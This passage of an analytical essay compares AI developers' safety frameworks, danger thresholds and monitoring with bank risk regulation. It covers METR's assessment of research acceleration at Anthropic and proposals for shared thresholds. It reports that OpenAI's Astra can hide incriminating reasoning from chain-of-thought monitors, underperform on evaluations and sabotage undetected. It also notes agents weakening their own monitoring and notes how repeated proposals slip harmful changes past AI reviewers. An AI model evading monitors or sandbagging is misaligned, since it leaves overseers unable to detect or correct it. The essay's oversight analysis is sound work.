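A company can avoid some of the delay by capping the benefit of a change until it has been reviewed, as the ECB now does. The old monitor keeps running beside the new one until the review is finished, and reviewers see any action that either monitor flags. Suppose the old monitor flags 1,000 actions a day and the new one flags 800, with 700 in common. Reviewers see 1,100 actions a day until the new monitor is approved, and 800 afterwards. The company immediately gets the 100 flags that only the new monitor raises, and the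 lower workload after approval gives it a reason to finish the review. It can also copy the FDA and agree in advance that routine retraining may go ahead if the new version passes certain tests.

Even so, a company whose AI systems write most of its software will probably want AI systems to review it too. Separate accounts for the proposer and the approver give little protection if the same model, with the same blind spots, does both jobs. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If each harmful change has a 5% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of 20 gets past is 64%, and an agent can produce 20 versions in an afternoon. The company should therefore count rejected proposals and bring in a person after the first few. It can also plant harmful changes among the ordinary proposals to estimate how many the AI reviewer misses.

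People can keep direct control of a small core even when they can't read everything else. The limits, the alert list and the rules on write access might fill a few pages and change only a few times a month, so a person could read every change in full. But the program that produces the suspicion scores is outside this core. It is much larger, and AI systems may have built and retrained it. If AI systems also wrote and reviewed the software that enforces write access, the company is relying on them for the separation that was supposed to constrain them. It is an open question how much of that software people would need to understand for themselves.

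Someone at the company also has to have final permission to change the core. Internal change control can stop an agent from loosening its own limits, but it can't stop management from loosening them or rewriting the company's safety framework.

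## AI developers' own danger thresholds and proposals for common ones

Anthropic issued at least five versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between February and July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write and revise their own. No supervisor approves changes to these frameworks, whereas a bank in the EU needs its supervisor's permission to make an important change to its risk model. The AI developer defines what counts as dangerous, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the definition.

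### What the thresholds measure

METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models, compared 12 published frameworks in 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight said when the company would stop developing a model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite this count and set the wording of three frameworks side by side:

| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | Threshold for AI research |
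|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: can attack many well-defended systems without human help | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

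OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. Harm also depends on how many attackers get the model and how well their targets defend themselves, so a model can cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Some of the thresholds use a fixed reference point. OpenAI compares the pace of research with the pace in 2024, and a model's help with biological weapons with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each new model with the best current tools instead, those would include last year's models, and a long series of small improvements might never count as dangerous.

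Developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they have sometimes assumed that it has. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that it was. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. EU banks must be similarly cautious when they are unsure how to classify a change to one of their models.

### How Anthropic has changed its thresholds

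Anthropic named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk in version 2.2 of its policy but set no threshold, explaining that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling that question, as Anterola and colleagues note. Anthropic kept testing its models' cyber skills, but the policy did not require it to act on any result.

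The gap made a difference two months later. Evaluators use a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to complete it in ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two attempts out of ten, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, which brought in extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's policy required no precautions for Mythos Preview, despite its better result, though the company may have taken some anyway.

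According to Mehta, Version 3.0 also replaced earlier commitments to pause with published roadmaps and regular risk reports. Outsiders can learn more from a report than from a promise, but a report doesn't commit the company to pausing.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons after models had arguably reached it. In April 2026, the company wrote that many models already gave the "significant help" the threshold described, if the text was read very literally. It said this reading missed the risks the policy was about, and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for these weapons among the policy's changes.

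Anthropic may well be right that the sentence was badly drafted, since a threshold that every model crosses doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. But a company that wanted to escape an inconvenient limit would also build a model that crosses the threshold as written, then explain that the wording was never meant that way, and then change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold when it technically has not. He would still like them to honour thresholds that they think should not count, because otherwise the commitment means little.

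A developer could make changes to its danger thresholds easier to judge by applying the old and new wording to the same AI models, much as EU banks run the old and new versions of a risk model on the same loans. If three AI models crossed a threshold under the old wording but not under the new, the developer would have to explain the different result for each one.

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its safety goals. An entry for 10 July 2026 concerns the constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic had planned to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. The entry gives both this old commitment and its replacement, so readers can see what changed without having saved the previous page.

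The law deals mainly with how a developer announces a change to its framework. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote to follow the Californian law closely, has a similar rule. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to record how and why they change their frameworks, and to give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

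Under these duties, a developer can still legally weaken a threshold as long as it publishes its reasons on time. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for falling below a shared minimum.

### How fast research at Anthropic is speeding up

Anthropic's threshold for AI research matters because faster research would make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The policy defines double the rate of progress as two years' progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81.

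Anthropic has changed the normal rate with which it compares current progress at least twice. Up to version 3.0, it was the trend from 2018 to 2024. By April 2026, it was the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and nobody can observe that rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the July version as using the fastest rate that developers sustained before AI contributed much. Because this rate is historical again, outsiders have a better chance of checking it, but it is a higher bar than an average. If progress in three earlier years was 12, 15 and 18 points, doubling the average takes 30 points a year and doubling the fastest takes 36.

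Anthropic's evidence on this threshold has drawn criticism all year. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

Anthropic's public August report said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review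 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So the August report understated the acceleration without stating a false number. It reported which side of the threshold the best estimate fell on, but not how close it was.

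Anthropic had come just as close to another limit in November 2025. In a trial of how much Claude Opus 4.5 helped people write biological protocols, the score with the model was 1.97 times the score without it, and the threshold was again 2. Two near misses are too few to prove anything, and neither estimate was precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If many more results were published, outsiders could check whether scores cluster just under the limits, much as Begley and colleagues compared banks with four exceptions to banks with five.

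In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence alone is less definite:

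| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

According to Brinsa, METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later pace look more impressive. METR relied on other evidence too, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for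 its work, though developers give it access to their models.

The threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises both findings.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. This may be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to run two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms, in turn, require both researchers' work and computing power to test ideas. If these two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms,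 or four to nine times. A company that set its threshold at "researchers work twice as fast" would therefore cross it long before one that set it at "models improve twice as fast".

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In early November, Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

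The policy allows for this, because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. Including expectations makes the check stricter, since a company that waits for observations learns about an acceleration only after it has happened. But the date of the crossing then depends on the company's own forecast, and two honest forecasters could choose dates months apart.

### OpenAI's harder-to-monitor model

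GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company responded by isolating the model more strictly, monitoring everything it did and wrote while working, and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.

The same overview reports that OpenAI finds Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers told it to, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which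 it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought will also raise fewer flags if the model reveals less there. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught half. OpenAI's other alignment tests point to a real improvement, and a second monitor that looks only at Astra's actions would help to show how large it is.

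The overview compares Astra with Sol throughout, but it doesn't say how low monitorability would have to fall for OpenAI to hold a model back. Without a set minimum, each new model could be slightly harder to monitor than the last and still look acceptable, as with the medical software that gets worse one approved update at a time. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously, but with a fixed limit, both its staff and outsiders would know when it had to hold a model back.

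### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

Two papers from July 2026 propose thresholds that developers would not be the only ones to write. Mehta adapts six mechanisms from the Basel rules to the systems that developers use internally, which face less regulation than the ones they sell and are often more capable.

| For banks | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital that rises with risk | More testing and tighter controls for riskier systems |
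| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing power, test results and incidents |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical expertise at the central bank | A government unit able to check developers' claims |

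Three metrics determine how strict the controls on a system are. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage it could do, and Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly people have tried to make it misbehave:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, as does the third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score, which has no formula yet. The score would combine results on how consistently a system refuses harmful requests, follows its policies and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure.

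Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, so its Compute-at-Risk is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below an illustrative limit of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier. A developer that discloses less faces tighter controls, whereas a bank under Basel II can gain from keeping its supervisor uncertain.

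The agent's testing looks extensive until the weights reduce it:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, so it may not gain users or tools, and it loses access to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit. The weights are placeholders, and they would let the developer reach 1,000 by adding about 1,370 hours from its own team, without any more outside testing. Mehta wants to discount repeated work, which would help, but a separate minimum for independent hours would address the problem directly.

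### An index that can fall during a surge

For the countercyclical part, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index. It would track how fast the total Compute-at-Risk of the leading developers is growing. It would also include two faster signals, which are results on standard tests of AI agents and any model that crosses a danger threshold declared in advance. The authority would have to make a public decision about the controls and explain why it did or did not follow the index. Like the credit guide for bank buffers, the index would not set the controls automatically.

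The index has a flaw that doesn't require anyone to game it. Because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the sector's leaders, an unchanged system's score falls when a rival advances, and the effect on a sector-wide total is worse. Suppose three developers' models have the same compute and reach, and the leader then doubles its model's autonomy:

| | Before | After, on the new scale | After, on the old scale |
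|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Second developer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third developer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

At the moment of the surge, the total falls by 29% on the new scale but rises by 42% on the old one. If all three developers double their models' autonomy together, the total on the new scale doesn't change. Growth in compute and the two faster signals might still reveal the surge, but the main measure would be evidence against it. A simple fix is to score both dates on the same scale before calculating the change, and to update the scale afterwards.

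Mehta borrows three remedies from banking to limit gaming of the metrics. The first is a set of standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, which would serve the same purpose as the output floor. Any trained assessor using them would give the same system the same values. Second, developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, so that readers could see if the gap between them widened. Third, outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting. The tables would work best if they relied on facts an auditor can verify, such as whether an agent can change software that customers use, rather than on the developer's opinion of the agent's autonomy.

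Mehta also argues that moving limits with the sector makes them harder to game, because developers can time their releases to stay just below a fixed limit. This is a fair argument for moving the limit, but not for moving the scale used to measure systems against it, because a scale that grows with what it measures can't show the growth.

The government body that would collect developers' reports on dangerous capabilities under the proposal could misuse them for surveillance, or to punish companies that fall out of favour. This danger has no close parallel in the disputes about bank models. Mehta suggests legal limits on the use of the data, judicial review and an expiry date, so that the scheme would end unless lawmakers renewed it.

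### A common minimum based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold for all developers, with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

- expected harm a year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success
- harm added by AI = the sum, over all kinds of attack, of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without it)
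- harm added under restricted access = exposure factor × harm added under public access

One example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords. The paper assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a $10,000 loss per success, for a total of $80 billion a year. If a new model raised attempts to 84 million and the success rate to 11%, the total would rise to $92.4 billion, an increase of $12.4 billion. If the developer gave access only to vetted customers and this cut exposure to 5% of the level under a public release, the increase would be about $0.6 billion.

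Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year across all types of attack. To bring that below $1 billion, a figure they take from SB 53, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The comparison is loose, because SB 53 refers to a single incident and most of the $68 billion comes from many small ones. Most of the inputs are the paper's own assumptions, and it leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Its starting figure for worldwide cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, public access would add about $14 billion of harm, still well above $1 billion. The result for vetted customers depends on guesses about how well the vetting works.

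The proposed cyber minimum, which does not depend on these sums, would trigger extra safeguards once a model could complete the whole 32-step network attack with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. However, with the method it names, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run can still trigger the safeguards. The number of attempts therefore matters a lot. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. If developers could choose the number of attempts, they could influence whether their models cross the threshold.

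### Why biology gave no number

For biological weapons, there is no data to put into the same formula. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the full chance of success, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Data on real attacks can correct a wrong estimate for cybercrime, but estimates for biological weapons rest on expert opinion alone, and later events are unlikely to show whether the experts were right.

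Tests of models don't fill the gap. An attacker would have to get through several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Suppose there were three stages with chances of 50%, 2% and 5%, for an overall chance of 0.05%. A model that made the first stage certain would double the overall chance to 0.1%, while one that raised each of the other two to 20% would increase it 40-fold, to 2%. Existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend heavily on information, and the best models already score near the maximum on some of these tests. They poorly cover the other stages, where practical laboratory skill and physical obstacles matter more.

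Anterola and colleagues therefore say what a threshold would need, without giving a figure. It would need expert estimates of how much a model helps at the difficult stages, including how uncertain those estimates are. They warn that these stages may not stay difficult, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already making some of them easier. They seem right not to give a number. A made-up figure would look as solid as the cyber one, and a developer could pass it without anyone knowing what passing meant.

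### A trend that absorbs the acceleration

For AI research, the paper looks for a threshold that all three developers have in effect accepted already. Anthropic's amounts to twice the normal pace for a year, and OpenAI's to five times the normal pace for several months. If "several" means three, both put a company the same distance ahead of the trend:

- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months ahead
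- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months ahead

Anterola and colleagues choose the five-times version, since a company would have to be moving faster to cross it. Their measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

- pace = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between them
- a company crosses the threshold if pace ÷ baseline pace is at least 5, over at least three months

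Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.5 by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, on scores that Anthropic calculated from benchmarks it chose. This was 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year, so Mythos did not cross the threshold.

The baseline has to come from a fixed period. Suppose progress starts at 15 points a year and the pace then rises by half every year:

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the year before | Compared with the original pace |
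|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 33.8 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 50.6 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 75.9 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

The company crosses the threshold in the fourth year if the baseline is fixed, but never crosses it if the baseline keeps updating, however fast research becomes, because each year's acceleration becomes part of the next year's baseline. The file-deletion alarm based on a 30-day average fails in the same way.

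Even if the comparison period is fixed, people can disagree about which period to use. If progress was slow during that period, later progress looks like a surge, as may have happened with Anthropic's. A company can also lower its measured pace by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos 134 days later, the ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 2.7. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to date models from when they become available inside the company, as METR's assessment did.

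The larger problem is that this minimum is very lenient. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace, far below five times, yet Anthropic says it has met its own threshold. A company that kept up double the normal pace would be one year ahead of the trend after one year and three years ahead after three, without ever crossing the common threshold. Measuring a company's lead over the fixed trend, instead of its pace over a few months, would detect both a sudden jump and a steady climb. With the baseline above, a 12-month lead would be 16.4 points. In its 134 days, Mythos had gained about ten points more than the trend predicted.

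### Where the comparison with banks fails

Both proposals depend on weaker measurements than a bank's, because AI developers have no balance sheet of capabilities to audit and the worst AI risks have produced few or no losses. Mehta also points out that lenders and investors continually reprice the risk of a shaky bank, but nobody does this for the danger an AI developer poses. A developer's share price would be a poor substitute because it reflects expected profits but leaves out most of the harm that would fall on other people.

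Credit booms build up over years, which gives supervisors time to argue about a buffer, whereas Mehta expects AI capabilities to surge within weeks or quarters. A developer could replace its AI model several times during the notice period that banks get before a countercyclical buffer rises.

If a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can lend to it and stop the panic from spreading. Mehta knows of no equivalent for a misaligned system that has spread, so it matters more to set the right limits beforehand.

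The last difference is that a loan can't recognise an inspection or change how its risk is measured. AI systems can sometimes recognise a test, and OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own monitoring. Bank rules guard against people who misreport the risk of a passive asset, whereas an AI overseer may have to guard against both a developer with a commercial interest and a system that can act on the check.

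Mehta anticipates the objection that, under these conditions, ratios and tiers would only look rigorous and would give false assurance. Mehta replies that the metrics are still provisional, to be calibrated and possibly rejected in trial exercises. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it would not be if a government relaxed controls because an untested index had fallen.

### Where AI systems are easier to inspect

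An AI overseer has one advantage over a bank supervisor. A developer can store an exact copy of a model and run it again years later, whereas a bank's staff, customers and markets never return to an earlier state. Stored copies would help the overseer measure the trend in AI research. If better software around a model raises its test scores, the overseer can rerun old models with the same software to see how much of the apparent progress came from the models themselves.

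An overseer of AI systems can also replay events. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks let the company compare two models on the same kind of work before customers used the new one. A bank can recalculate the risk of its old loans with a new model, but it can't find out what would have happened if it had lent to different people in 2007.

Logs can record every command an agent runs and every file it touches, which is far more detail than a bank keeps on a borrower. The chain of thought is a less reliable part of the record, as Astra shows, but a properly protected log records a file's deletion regardless of what the model wrote about it.

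An outside overseer needs access to use any of this. METR assessed Anthropic using records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the unreleased models. Anthropic had invited METR and could decline individual requests, whereas the ECB's inspectors do not need an invitation from the bank.
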